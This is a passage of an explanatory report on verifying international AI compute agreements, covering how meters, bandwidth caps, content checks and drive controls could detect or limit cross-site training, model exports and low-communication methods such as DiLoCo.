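Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested how little data might help a weaker model. A small model attempted a problem, asked a larger one ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, and tried again, so the larger model contributed only ten bits. On the easier benchmarks, the small model then solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that it had failed but the larger model could solve. Much of the improvement came from the questioning itself. On one set of school mathematics problems, the small model corrected 23 percent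 of these failures with the larger model's answers and 19 percent when it answered its own questions. Each exchange helps with only one problem, so it is not a way to copy the larger model.

Knowledge of how to train a model can take up even less space. RAND's follow-up to its 2024 report considers algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training cheaper or models better. Employees can pass these on in conversation, and a written description might take up a few kilobytes, less than a photograph sent to the chatbot.

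## Recognizing training shared between sites

Two sites that train one model together normally have to exchange data repeatedly until the training ends, which gives the verifier more chances to notice than a dataset upload or checkpoint export, which may happen only once. But newer training methods have greatly reduced the amount of data exchanged and made the exchanges less regular.

### Why the sites exchange updates

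Suppose two sites start with identical copies of a model, and each has half of the training data. One of the model's weights is 0.5000. From its first batch, one site calculates that the weight should increase by 0.0004, and the other calculates 0.0002. The sites send each other these numbers, average them, and both change the weight to 0.5003. They do the same for every other weight, so their copies are still identical when they begin the next batch.

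Without the exchange, the weight would be 0.5004 at one site and 0.5002 at the other. The difference hardly matters after one step, but after many thousands of steps the operator has two different models, each trained on half of the data. Averaging them at that point may not help. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) compares the problem to descending two parallel valleys, where the average of the two positions may be on the hill between them.

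In the standard method, the sites exchange the whole gradient at every step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate the resulting traffic for DeepSeek-R1, whose gradient takes up 1.342 TB. They assume 10 seconds per step, so each site sends and receives an average of about 134 GB/s. That is 1.8 times the example site's estimated outgoing traffic and 96 times its incoming prompt traffic, so any working meter would show it.

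The link also has to be much faster than this average, because the chips sit idle until the combined gradient arrives. The operator would need about 10.7 Tb/s in each direction to finish the exchange in one second out of every ten.

### Exchanging updates less often

Low-communication training avoids most of this traffic. Its best-known method, DiLoCo, dates from 2023 and comes from researchers at Google DeepMind. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, describe the original procedure before improving on it:

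1. All *M* sites start with the same weights, θ. Each trains alone for *H* steps on its own share of the data and ends up with its own weights, θₘ.
2. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
3. The sites exchange these differences and average them, Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_*M*) / *M*.
4. Each site uses the average to update the old weights θ, taking into account the direction of earlier updates, and starts the next round from the result.

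The list of differences has one number per weight, so each exchange is as large as before, but average traffic is lower because the sites exchange only once every *H* steps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used 500 steps in a small test. With the 671-billion-weight model and 10-second steps, this would mean one exchange every 83 minutes, and the average would fall to 0.27 GB/s each way. That is only 0.4 percent of the example site's outgoing baseline but about a fifth of its incoming baseline, so the verifier should pay more attention to incoming traffic.

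Waiting longer between exchanges makes training less efficient, because the copies of the model drift apart. Rahman models efficiency as 1 − α log₁₀ *H*, where *H* is the number of training steps between exchanges and α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion weights. The efficiency loss is about 8 percent at 50 steps and 13 percent at 500, which an operator with spare chips could probably accept.

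### Tests of low-communication training

Douillard and colleagues made three changes to DiLoCo. The sites exchange one part of the model at a time, keep training while the data is in transit, and send each number in four bits. In one test, two groups of chips trained a model with a billion weights on 250 billion tokens. The new method exchanged 11 TB, 400 times less than the standard method's 4,418 TB, and reached the same final error. Exchanging only once every 100 steps cut the traffic by a factor of 100, and using four-bit numbers cut it by another factor of four.

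The largest model trained had 4 billion weights. The figures for a 100-billion-weight model come only from a simulation of the network. To keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time, the standard method needed about 300 Gb/s between sites, and the new method needed between 1 and 5 Gb/s.

These results don't automatically transfer to other setups. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports an attempt to use only one of the three changes, training while the data is in transit, on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. According to the paper, the method also needs to exchange the model in parts to stay stable. An operator training in secret would have to find and fix problems like this, perhaps through several failed runs.

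*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, describes a later version in which sites exchange parts of the model with a central synchronizer and never wait for one another. The team trained models of up to 9 billion weights this way and matched the standard method's test results. Some coordination still helped when chips of different speeds trained together. The average score on text tests was 51.4 when the synchronizer merged whatever arrived first, 54.4 when it waited for everyone, and 55.3 when it waited for a short, flexible time.

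The largest published DiLoCo-type run that Rahman knew of in spring 2026 took place over the ordinary internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens by an average of about 17 participants at a time. Each participant used at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, training alone for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then pausing for about 70 seconds to exchange updates. An earlier internet run, INTELLECT-1, trained a model with 10 billion weights and paused for more than eight minutes after every 38 minutes of training. Another internet run, Consilience, trained a model with 40 billion weights.

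Covenant-72B performed about as well as Meta's older Llama 2 70B, scoring 67.1 against 65.6 on a test of general knowledge and 80.6 against 84.3 on a test of everyday reasoning. By Rahman's count, the run took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of the draft treaty's limit. So people who mostly didn't know each other have already trained a model over the internet at a scale the treaty would allow only with approval.

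The participants sent only the 64 numbers largest in magnitude out of every 4,096 in an update, and added the rest to the next update. With 14 bits for each number and its position, an update is about 2 GB, 146 times smaller than at four bytes per weight. Lidin and colleagues give the participants' connection speeds as 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads, which are too slow for the 70-second pause. Uploading 2 GB would take more than two minutes, and downloading the updates of 19 others would take about ten. The figures would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, so the run is better evidence of how much updates can be compressed than of how slow the links can be.

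Scher and Thiergart expected the savings from rare exchanges and from compression to multiply together, and the Covenant run used both methods. This table shows the methods applied to two sites training the 671-billion-weight model, again with 10-second steps.

| Method | Size of one exchange, each way | Time between exchanges | Average, each way | Compared with incoming prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
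| Every step, two bytes per weight | 1.34 TB | 10 seconds | 134 GB/s | 96 times |
| Every 500 steps, two bytes per weight | 1.34 TB | 83 minutes | 0.27 GB/s | 19 percent |
| Every 100 steps, four bits per weight | 336 GB | 17 minutes | 0.34 GB/s | 24 percent |
| Every 30 steps, Covenant's compression | 18 GB | 5 minutes | 61 MB/s | 4 percent |
| Every 500 steps, Covenant's compression | 18 GB | 83 minutes | 3.7 MB/s | 0.3 percent |

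All five rows are calculations. The last row is the most speculative because the Covenant model was about a ninth of this size and its participants exchanged updates every 30 steps.

### What the meter would record

Training shared between sites is easiest to recognize when the operator uses the original DiLoCo method and doesn't try to hide it. Every 83 minutes, 1.34 TB leaves for one address and 1.34 TB arrives from it. Over a 100 Gb/s link, the exchange takes a little under two minutes, during which incoming traffic is about ten times its usual level. A counter that the verifier reads every five minutes would still show four times the usual level. Ordinary business produces few patterns like this. Databases in two cities also exchange changes with each other, but the amount usually rises and falls with customers' activity over the day.

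In this simple method the chips wait during the exchange, so the site's power use should fall as its traffic rises. A verifier who also has a power meter could look for the drop in power and the rise in traffic together. However, operators already have reasons to smooth out dips in power use. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* describes software that gives chips extra work when activity drops, along with on-site energy storage, both intended to protect the grid.

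Most of this pattern is a matter of choice:

| Feature | Does shared training require it? | How it can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Updates leave and arrive | Yes, if the site contributes to the model and uses the others' work | Compression can make them much smaller |
| Many repetitions | Usually | The sites can take turns, or merge their copies once |
| Similar amounts in both directions | No | Each site may download the updates of many others |
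| A fixed partner address | No | The data can go through cloud storage or a relay |
| Regular timing | No | Sites can work at their own pace, and the operator can add random delays |
| Short bursts | No | The sites can exchange a small part of the model at every step |
| A quick reply | No, in low-communication training | Delays on the line are tiny compared with the time between exchanges |

Each Covenant participant, for example, uploaded its update to cloud storage, and the others downloaded it from there, so the participants never connected to each other directly. At a meter, this would look like a company using an outside storage provider, with up to 19 times as much data coming in as going out. In the Google team's design, the partner is a synchronizer that needs only ordinary processors, so a verifier who traced the traffic to its building might find no AI chips there.

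The Google team also tested adding groups of chips for part of a run, to imitate computers that are free only at certain times of day. An inference site could join a training run at night, when it has fewer customers. But it would first have to download the current state of the model, which would be several terabytes for a model with 671 billion weights.

A forbidden run can also be much smaller than the standard example. Suppose the example site and an undeclared site each use 1,000 GPUs to train a model with 91 billion weights. At the speeds used earlier, they reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. If they exchange data every 500 steps without compression, they make 250 exchanges of 182 GB each way. This averages 36 MB/s each way, less than 3 percent of the example site's incoming prompt traffic. The run uses 0.5 percent of the example site's chips, which auditors of chip use might overlook.

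However, the repetition makes the hash checks more useful. The 250 exchanges add up to 45.5 TB in each direction, or about 0.05 percent of what the site sends out in those two weeks. If the operator disguised them as chatbot answers, about 6,200 random samples would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false group. Detecting a single 1 TB export on one day with the same probability would take three times as many samples. With Covenant's compression at the same interval, the exchanges would total only about 0.6 TB, and the verifier would need about 450,000 samples.

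The operator could also avoid repeated exchanges by training in turns. The declared site would do the first half of the work and send a full training checkpoint of about 1.2 TB to the other site, which would do the rest. This would take twice as long because only one site works at a time, but the meter would record a single checkpoint export instead of 250 exchanges. A verifier who looks only for repeated two-way traffic would miss this arrangement.

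### Runs that involve no declared site

Rahman's simulation models a developer who trains across many small sites instead of in large data centers. The developer keeps each site at or below the computing power of 16 H100s so that none has to be registered under the draft treaty. The sites have ordinary 100 Mb/s internet connections, and the run can last up to 740 days. For each arrangement, the simulation reduces the total computing power to account for infrequent exchanges, compression and the averaging of many copies. Averaging usually causes the largest reduction, leaving 15 to 90 percent of the original efficiency.

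| Training compute | Number of sites | Hardware cost | Compute a single data center would need for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The 10²⁴ in the first row is the target, and the last column is higher because the cheapest arrangement slightly exceeds it. In the largest run, almost four-fifths of the computing power is wasted, partly because the small sites can't hold a model large enough to use it well. The run would still break a rule based on FLOP, but the resulting model would be weaker than one would expect from the FLOP count.

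Slower connections increase the hardware cost. The hardware for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run costs $13 million at 1 Gb/s, $31 million at 100 Mb/s, $119 million at 30 Mb/s and $2.8 billion at 10 Mb/s.

The upper end of these results is uncertain. Rahman based the penalties on experiments with models of at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and that nobody reports the project for up to two years. The result for 10²⁴ FLOP seems much more reliable, since training at that scale needs only two sites and a model about the size of Covenant-72B.

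Rahman rates monitoring internet traffic as a very weak defense because each site needs less than 40 Mb/s, which is within the average American household's connection, and can vary its timing or hide its partners' addresses. That rating applies to searching for unknown sites among millions of internet connections. A verifier at a declared site is in a much better position, with only a few cables to watch and the ability to demand to check the data. But if no declared site takes part in the run, none of its traffic passes through the verifier's meters. For such runs, Rahman recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, inspecting suspected sites at short notice, and requiring registration of clusters with a lot of memory as well as those with a lot of computing power.

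An operator might still want to involve a declared site to save time. By Rahman's figures, the two small sites would need about a year and a half to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while the example site can do it in three and a half hours.

### Reinforcement learning across sites

Reinforcement learning is easier to split between sites because much of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which is ordinary inference. One site can do the training and occasionally send new weights to the others. Those sites generate attempts and send back the text with its scores, so they never have to send gradients.

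Suppose the example site secretly generates attempts for a trainer elsewhere. Once an hour it receives the latest version of the 671-billion-weight model, at one byte per weight, and returns a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. The weights come to 671 GB and the attempts to about 40 GB of plain text. Incoming traffic rises by 13 percent, and outgoing traffic by less than 0.02 percent. Generating that much text would take about 1 percent of the site's chips for an hour. If the declared site is the trainer, the weights go out and the text comes in.

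A verifier who looks for similar amounts of data in both directions would miss either arrangement, and the text leaving an inference site is the same kind of data as its normal output. A better sign is the repeated arrival of slightly different models, because a site that serves customers rarely needs a new version every hour. If the agreement included a registry of permitted models, each version would need an entry, and attempts generated by an unregistered version should fail the check that reruns prompts on the declared model. That check might miss early versions that differ only slightly from the declared one.

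The trainer could also send adapters instead of whole models. Sending one 1.6 GB adapter an hour, the size estimated earlier for a model with 405 billion weights, would add less than 0.1 percent to the incoming traffic. Normal business traffic can also resemble shared training, since companies send new models to their inference sites and collect conversations to improve the next version. That cycle usually takes weeks or months.

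There is little evidence on this subject. Rahman assumes that reinforcement learning is easier to spread over several sites than the initial training of a model, but doesn't simulate it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that both reinforcement learning and adapters could weaken methods for recognizing training by its traffic, and leave the question to later work.

### Training that the operator has declared

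Some companies openly train across distant sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes two of its Fairwater data centers, which are roughly 1,000 kilometers apart and connected by a dedicated network. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. Microsoft plans to add more sites and wants them to work together on a single training job. It gives land and electricity as the reasons for building so far apart.

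The network has 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, some of it new and some that Microsoft already owned. Light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber, so distance alone adds little delay to a training step of several seconds. Microsoft's announcements describe the network's purpose but not the capacity between the two sites or the results of a model trained across them.

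An agreement could allow such links or forbid them. Cankaya remarks that they carry extreme bandwidth and are hard to secure. The standard method's 134 GB/s adds up to 11.6 PB a day in each direction, nearly twice the example site's outgoing traffic. The operator would have to store all of it for later checks or be able to reproduce it. A second training run could also be hidden in this traffic. If it exchanged 0.27 GB/s, it would make up only 0.2 percent of the declared stream. A complete ban would be simpler to enforce, because any confirmed exchange of updates would be a violation.

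On the other hand, a ban would make an expensive network much less useful, and the country that owns it might refuse to sign. A dedicated link between declared sites is also easier to check than a connection to a carrier hub.

How disruptive a ban would be depends on what else the agreement allows. Under the draft treaty, the example site could finish the largest permitted run in a few hours, so almost nobody would need a second site and a ban would disrupt little. If the agreement instead allowed the largest training runs under supervision, the companies that do them might have no single site with enough power.

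The parties could also allow shared training only with low-communication methods. With an exchange every 500 steps, daily traffic would fall from 11.6 PB to 23 TB each way, which is easy to store. The operator would lose some efficiency, and nobody has shown that the methods work for the largest models. Checking the updates would also take more computation. If each site has 1,000 GPUs, redoing one site's part of a single 10-second step takes about 3 GPU-hours, but redoing the 500 steps behind one DiLoCo update takes about 1,400. The operator could reduce that computation by saving copies of the model between exchanges.

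When both sites are declared, the verifier can put a tap at each end of the link. The byte counts will differ slightly because networks resend lost packets, but the hashes of the unencrypted content should match. Sealed computers can then repeat a randomly chosen training step, using a saved copy of the model and the data for that step, and compare the result with the update that crossed the link.

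The number of exchanges also roughly measures the size of the run. In the example with 91 billion weights, each exchange represents about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP of training. If the operator had declared a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the verifier would expect about 125 exchanges, and the operator would have to explain a 200th. This estimate works only if the operator has correctly reported the number of steps between exchanges, which the sealed computers would have to confirm.

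### When the partner is undeclared

When the partner site is undeclared, the verifier has a record from only one end of the link, and the address in it may belong to a carrier hub or a storage provider rather than the partner. A suspicious flow is therefore a reason to ask questions.

The verifier could first ask who the partner is, what the data is for, and why it moves in both directions. A bank that keeps copies of its accounts in two cities can answer these questions quickly and show a contract. If the data passes through cloud storage, the operator should also produce the provider's records of who downloaded it.

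If the answers are unsatisfactory, the verifier could choose hashes from several of the suspicious transfers and have the sealed computers open the matching data. An uncompressed update is easy to recognize because it is a long list of small numbers arranged like a model's weights. A compressed one might look like random data. The operator should then have to provide the program that reads it, since the other site must have the same program. Refusing could itself count as a breach under the rule from nuclear agreements described earlier.

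If the data turns out to be model updates, the operator should give the verifier copies of the model from before and after several exchanges, along with an account of what every chip was doing at the time. The declared site's share of the work may be below the legal limit, so the verifier also needs to know how much computing the partner site did. If the partner is in a country that has joined the agreement, the verifier could request an inspection there. Otherwise, it could ask the operator to stop the exchanges until someone has identified the other site.

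## Capping external bandwidth

A bandwidth cap slows all traffic on a link, even when no one is monitoring it. A meter only records traffic, so a verifier relying on one may learn of a 1 TB export only after it has finished. A tight cap can stretch the same export over days, which gives the verifier time to notice it and ask questions. But a cap doesn't show what the data is, so an operator can still break the agreement by sending prohibited data slowly.

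### Rate caps, quotas and hardware limits

A rate cap limits how many bytes can cross a link each second, while a volume quota limits how many can cross in a day or a month. A rate cap of 1 MB/s and a quota of 86.4 GB a day allow the same daily total, but under the quota the operator could send it all in seven seconds over a 100 Gb/s link. Quotas suit honest work better because large files tend to come in bursts, but they also suit low-communication training for the same reason. Two sites training a model with 8 billion weights could exchange a 16 GB update five times a day without waiting under this quota, whereas each exchange would take more than four hours under the rate cap.

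An operator can set either limit in a router's software within minutes and remove it just as fast. A limit set by the installed hardware is harder to evade. If the transceivers on a link run at 1 Gb/s, the link can't go faster until someone replaces them, and the verifier can watch for that with a camera pointed at the socket.

Ordinary servers have network cards that are much faster than a useful cap. *DualPath* (2026) describes a standard Nvidia server in which each of the eight GPUs has its own 400 Gb/s network card for traffic between GPUs. Another card of up to 400 Gb/s connects the server to storage. In a block of 32 servers, these storage cards could together carry 12.8 Tb/s, more than 16,000 times the estimated 0.77 Gb/s of chatbot answers that the block sends. The verifier could limit the storage cards without slowing the traffic between GPUs, but the servers would then load models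 from the site's own disks more slowly.

### How long a transfer takes

The time for a transfer depends on the capacity left over by permitted traffic:

transfer time = size ÷ (cap − permitted traffic)

Suppose the example site sends its answers in the compact format of two bytes per token, which takes about 600 MB/s, and the cap is 700 MB/s. The spare rate is then about 100 MB/s.

| Data | 1 MB/s spare | 100 MB/s spare | 10 GB/s spare |
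|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 GB (an adapter) | 27 minutes | 16 seconds | Under a second |
| 1 TB (a model) | 11.6 days | 2.8 hours | 100 seconds |
| 7.3 TB (a small text corpus) | 84 days | 20 hours | 12 minutes |
| 60 TB (a large text corpus) | 1.9 years | 6.9 days | 100 minutes |

The operator can also increase the spare rate by turning customers away. If the example site stopped serving them, the full 700 MB/s would be free and the operator could export a 1 TB model in 24 minutes. A byte counter would show the usual total, but customers would notice the loss of service.

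### Why the place of the cap matters

The example site sends about 75 GB/s when it uses the bulky format of 250 bytes per token. A cap at that level would not prevent a model export, because whenever demand falls by a tenth, 7.5 GB/s becomes free, enough to send a 1 TB model in a little over two minutes.

The parties could instead cap each of the site's 781 groups of 256 GPUs at 1 MB/s, but the agreement would also have to limit the site's total rate. One group would need 11.6 days to send the model. If every group sent a different part, the site would send 781 MB/s and the whole model would leave in about 21 minutes.

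A cap on the site's total traffic would keep a 1 TB model from leaving within 30 days only if the spare rate stayed below 386 kB/s. That is less than 0.1 percent of the site's traffic even in the compact format, and no operator can predict its customers' demand so precisely. So a cap alone can't keep a model of this size inside the example site.

Caps on the groups are more useful against large training runs because they keep the groups from working together as one big machine. Most research on caps has had this purpose.

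### From the fixed set to a 1 Mb/s limit

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of capping external bandwidth to a 2024 proposal by Kulp and co-authors for a "fixed set", a group of chips with only a slow connection to everything else. It also describes an adjustable version, in which each chip checks the identity of the chips it communicates with, and a regulator can raise or lower how many chips each one may connect to.

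Bennett School's *Aim policies at ‘hardware’ to ensure AI safety, say experts* (2024) reported on a proposal for "compute caps", built-in limits on how many other chips each AI chip can connect with. Later that year, Wasil and colleagues listed a networking limit among the rules an agreement could set for data centers.

Fixed sets have practical problems. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so the operator needs a secure way to replace them without adding extra ones. An attacker may also need to tamper with only one device per group, because each group could combine its own updates first and the compromised device could then pass the result to the other groups.

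Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to chips already in use, by limiting the network equipment around them. They calculated an example limit for groups of 128 GPUs, based on Meta's Llama model with 405 billion weights:

1. In standard training, each group sends and receives 812 GB every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s each way.
2. For inference, the group needs at most about 85 kB/s for its tokens, roughly 1.5 million times less.
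3. Low-communication methods might reduce the training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 MB/s.
4. To make even this training about 100 times slower, the limit should be about 125 kB/s, or 1 Mb/s.

Scher and Thiergart present this limit as an illustration, and it already looks too low. At the speeds DeepSeek has reported since, 128 of the example site's GPUs take in about 221,000 prompt tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 470 kB/s, nearly four times the limit. Scher and Thiergart expect that tokens could be compressed much further. Without further compression, the parties would have to raise the limit to about 470 kB/s, and it would then slow the training in step 3 by a factor of 28 instead of 100.

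### A test on four GPUs

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a test of such limits on real hardware. Their two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud each had two Nvidia A100 GPUs and were connected by a 100 Gb/s link. A small program on each server reported the network counters every 15 seconds, and the researchers compared five-minute averages.

The researchers trained two small language models across both servers, a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a Mixtral model with 3.7 billion. For comparison, they ran other models to generate text, images and five-second videos. They also trained the Llama model again with DiLoCo, with the servers exchanging updates only once every 500 steps.

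| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo training | Almost none, with spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Writing text | About 10 kB/s |
| Drawing images | Peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Making videos | Below 1 MB/s, with long pauses |
| Loading a model | Above 1 MB/s, once at the start |

DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the run was still easy to detect because its spikes were at least 150 times higher than a 1 MB/s threshold. The researchers chose two alarms, one for traffic above 1 MB/s and one for more than 2 GB in an hour. They consider the second more reliable because short peaks can be misleading or fall between two readings.

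They also suggest 1 MB/s as an enforced limit and expect it to keep forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time. They report no run under such a limit, but at that rate the standard run's 10 TB would take roughly 116 days to cross the link, and the DiLoCo run's 100 GB would take roughly 28 hours. The limit would therefore make the standard run impractical but delay the DiLoCo run by only about a day.

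A more careful operator could probably have avoided both alarms. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, the model trained over the internet, an update for an 8-billion-weight model would be about 220 MB. Sending one hourly update at a steady rate would add only about 60 kB/s. The operator could also send a 1.6 GB adapter, which is too small to trigger the hourly alarm, between two readings.

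Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that they used only four GPUs and small models, and that their program watched the main network connection and the connections inside each server but not management networks. The operator would run the program on its own machines and could easily make it report false numbers, so the researchers see this version as a way to build confidence within one country. They mention that Amodo has built a prototype limiter from programmable network cards, which would be a step toward enforcing the limit outside the operator's main software.

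Results from four GPUs may also change at a larger scale. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) studied training and inference on up to 4,096 GPUs. It found that slowing the network hardly affects some workloads until a certain point, where their performance drops sharply. That point varies a lot between workloads. Sarbakysh and Moskvin roughly estimate that a group of 72 modern GPUs would need about 1.4 MB/s for text alone, which is above their own limit.

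### What carries over to external links

The experiment tested a link inside a cluster. Training and inference are much harder to separate by volume at the edge of a site, because inference traffic grows with the number of GPUs, while two sites training a model together exchange one set of updates for the whole model however many GPUs each has.

For the 671-billion-weight model, the standard method's 134 GB/s is about 170,000 times the compact text output of a single 256-GPU group, but only about 220 times the output of the whole example site. DiLoCo averages 0.27 GB/s, which is less than the site's normal output even in the compact format. A cap high enough for the chatbot's traffic would therefore also allow DiLoCo if the operator gave up some of that traffic.

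Some of the findings should still apply to external links. Loading a model will exceed any tight limit there too, so the agreement needs an exception for it. An alarm based on hourly volume is likely to be more reliable than one based on short peaks, although the parties would have to set its threshold from the site's own traffic.

### What a cap costs permitted work

A cap tight enough to delay a forbidden transfer also delays permitted ones of the same size:

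| Permitted transfer | 100 MB/s spare | 10 GB/s spare |
|---|---|---|
| A new 1 TB model | 2.8 hours | 100 seconds |
| One exchange of updates in declared training, 1.34 TB | 3.7 hours | 2.2 minutes |
| A backup of one 15 TB training checkpoint | 42 hours | 25 minutes |
| 1 PB of customers' data, moved after a disaster | 116 days | 28 hours |
| The television company's 2 PB archive | 231 days | 2.3 days |

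A cap that applies only to the external links adds a modest delay to loading new models, because one copy has to cross the boundary and the internal network can then distribute it to all the groups. The delay is much longer if the cap applies to each group. Scher and Thiergart calculate that loading the 405-billion-weight Llama model would take about 75 days at the 1 Mb/s in their example.

Image generation needs a higher cap than the four-GPU test suggests. If the 700 kB/s came from two or four GPUs working at full speed, a group of 256 would produce 45 to 90 MB/s. A cap that allowed this would still block standard training, but not necessarily low-communication training. With Covenant's compression and an exchange every 30 steps, training even the 671-billion-weight model needs only about 61 MB/s. A text-only site could have a much lower cap, so the agreement might have to specify which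 services each site or group may offer. Video needed less bandwidth in the test because the GPUs took longer to make each clip, but faster video models could change that.

Companies can usually delay backups, and can make them smaller by sending only the parts that have changed. Disaster recovery is more urgent, because if a fire closes one site, the operator has to move customers to another site and copy their data there quickly. A cap high enough to allow this would be very loose on ordinary days. The agreement could let the operator lift the cap in an emergency and notify the verifier at once, but the verifier would then need a way to check that the emergency was real.

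For declared training across several sites, a spare rate of 10 GB/s would be too slow for the standard method, since the sites would have to wait more than two minutes for an exchange after each 10-second step. If they exchanged only every 500 steps, the wait would be less than 3 percent of the training time. At 100 MB/s, the same schedule would make them wait 3.7 hours after every 83 minutes of training. If the agreement allows cross-site training, a separate link with its own taps is probably better than a higher cap for the whole site.

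A fixed cap also becomes more restrictive as chips improve. According to *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026), the speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs grew about 48 percent a year from 2020 to 2025, while network capacity grew 25 to 32 percent. A 256-GPU group that now sends 0.77 MB/s of compact answers would exceed 1 MB/s in about eight months if its output grew as fast as chip speeds. The parties would have to keep raising the cap, and each increase would make forbidden transfers faster.

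### Letting large files through

The simplest exception is to lift the cap at set times. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that normally allows 1 Mb/s and opens a 400 Gb/s connection once every 48 hours. Inspectors could check its position on a camera without learning anything about the data. This would still hinder shared training. At 10 seconds per step, the groups would train alone for about 17,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 in the DiLoCo tests. But it would do little to prevent an export, because a single connection could carry 30 TB in a ten-minute window.

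Sarbakysh and Moskvin briefly suggest that large files could instead pass through a server that the verifier trusts. They didn't build one, but for a new model arriving at the example site it could work like this:

1. The operator declares the model and sends it to a staging server at the boundary, over a fast link that ends there.
2. The server computes the hashes of the files and compares them with the registry of permitted models.
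3. If they match, the server sends the files into the site over a second fast link, which only the server can use.
4. All other traffic stays under the cap.

The operator couldn't swap the files after the check, because the server sends its own copy. If the second link carries data only inward, nobody can use it to export a model. A permitted export would need a similar server for outbound data.

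The server handles complete models, so the operator has to trust it too. The parties could build it like the sealed computers described earlier. The server also has to check the files, which is easy for a registered model but not for a customer's encrypted backup. Such backups could stay under the cap, which would slow down the customer's upload but also any training data hidden in it.

### Caps or content checks

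Caps are simple and private. The verifier needs to know only that the limit is in place, and the operator doesn't have to submit hashes or keep old traffic for later checks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install basic software limits in a couple of person-weeks. Content checks cost much more, mainly because of storage. A cap also limits a violation while it is happening, whereas a content check may find it months later.

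A bandwidth cap can't distinguish a permitted model from a forbidden one, and it works only if the forbidden data is large compared with the permitted traffic.

| Goal | What a cap can do | What content checks can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent standard training across groups or sites | Make it impractically slow, if the limit is well below 134 GB/s | Recognize the updates in random samples |
| Prevent low-communication training | Slow it down, less so with strong compression | Recognize the updates if the operator provides the program that reads them |
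| Keep a 1 TB model inside a busy inference site | Very little | Find the export later, if the sample includes part of it |
| Keep out a 60 TB text corpus | Delay it by days or longer | Identify the text unless the operator has hidden it well |
| Keep an adapter inside | Almost nothing | Find it only with luck or a tip |
| Allow permitted models and stop others | Nothing without a staging server | Compare the files with a registry |

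Advances in training methods will probably make caps less useful over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore predicts only modest, near-term benefits from limits on connections between chips, and recommends such limits only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computing power.

Combining a bandwidth cap with content checks makes more sense than choosing one. Suppose the verifier needs three days to notice an unusual transfer and get an answer from the operator. Exporting a 1 TB model would take longer than that only if the spare rate were below about 3.9 MB/s. A research site that sends out only short reports could accept such a limit, and the verifier could then check the few large exports that need an exception. The example site couldn't accept it, so the verifier would have to rely mainly on content checks.

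A tight cap also gives the operator a reason to bypass the network. At 1 MB/s, a 1 TB model takes 11.6 days to send, but it fits on a drive that someone can carry out in a pocket.

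## Storage media carried in and out

Network meters don't record data carried into or out of a data center on drives. Even if the operator has declared every link and every meter works, the verifier can miss a training corpus that arrives in a delivery van or a model that leaves in a technician's bag.

### How much a drive holds

The largest hard drives now hold 44 TB, and Seagate is shipping them in volume to two large cloud companies (Seagate, 2026). Solid-state drives (SSDs), which store data on memory chips instead of spinning disks, can hold far more. Micron's *Redefining rack-scale density with breakthrough energy efficiency versus hard drives* (2026) announces a 245 TB SSD, the largest on sale according to the company. One version comes in the standard 2.5-inch format, about 10 by 7 by 1.5 centimeters. TechRadar's *No AI GPU, no problem* lists the uncompressed capacity of an LTO-10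 magnetic tape cartridge as 30 TB.

| Medium | Capacity | Number for 1 PB | Number for a 60 TB text corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card for phones and cameras | 2 TB | 500 | 30 |
| LTO-10 tape | 30 TB | 34 | 2 |
| Hard drive | 44 TB | 23 | 2 |
| SSD | 245 TB | 5 | 1 |

Delivering a petabyte once a day moves 8 × 10¹⁵ bits in 86,400 seconds, or about 93 Gb/s. Five SSDs in a small box can therefore replace a 100 Gb/s link running almost at full speed all day. However, someone has to copy the data before anyone can use it, which adds time. If the petabyte arrives on 23 hard drives of 44 TB each, copying it takes 44 hours at 280 MB/s per drive, a typical speed for a large hard drive, even with all the drives running at once. A 1 TB model fits on a single memory card or portable SSD and takes 17 minutes to copy at 1 GB/s.

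A drive at the gate of a declared site isn't suspicious in itself. Companies openly ship data on drives when their connections are too slow. From 2016 to 2024, Amazon offered a truck that could carry 100 PB. It stopped offering its smaller Snowball devices to new customers in November 2025, and now directs them to online transfer, partner companies, or terminals where they can plug in their own drives. But Microsoft released a 525 TB version of its Data Box in 2025, and Google lends out appliances of up to 300 TB. Under the draft SL5 security standard described earlier, large transfers would also go on encrypted media.

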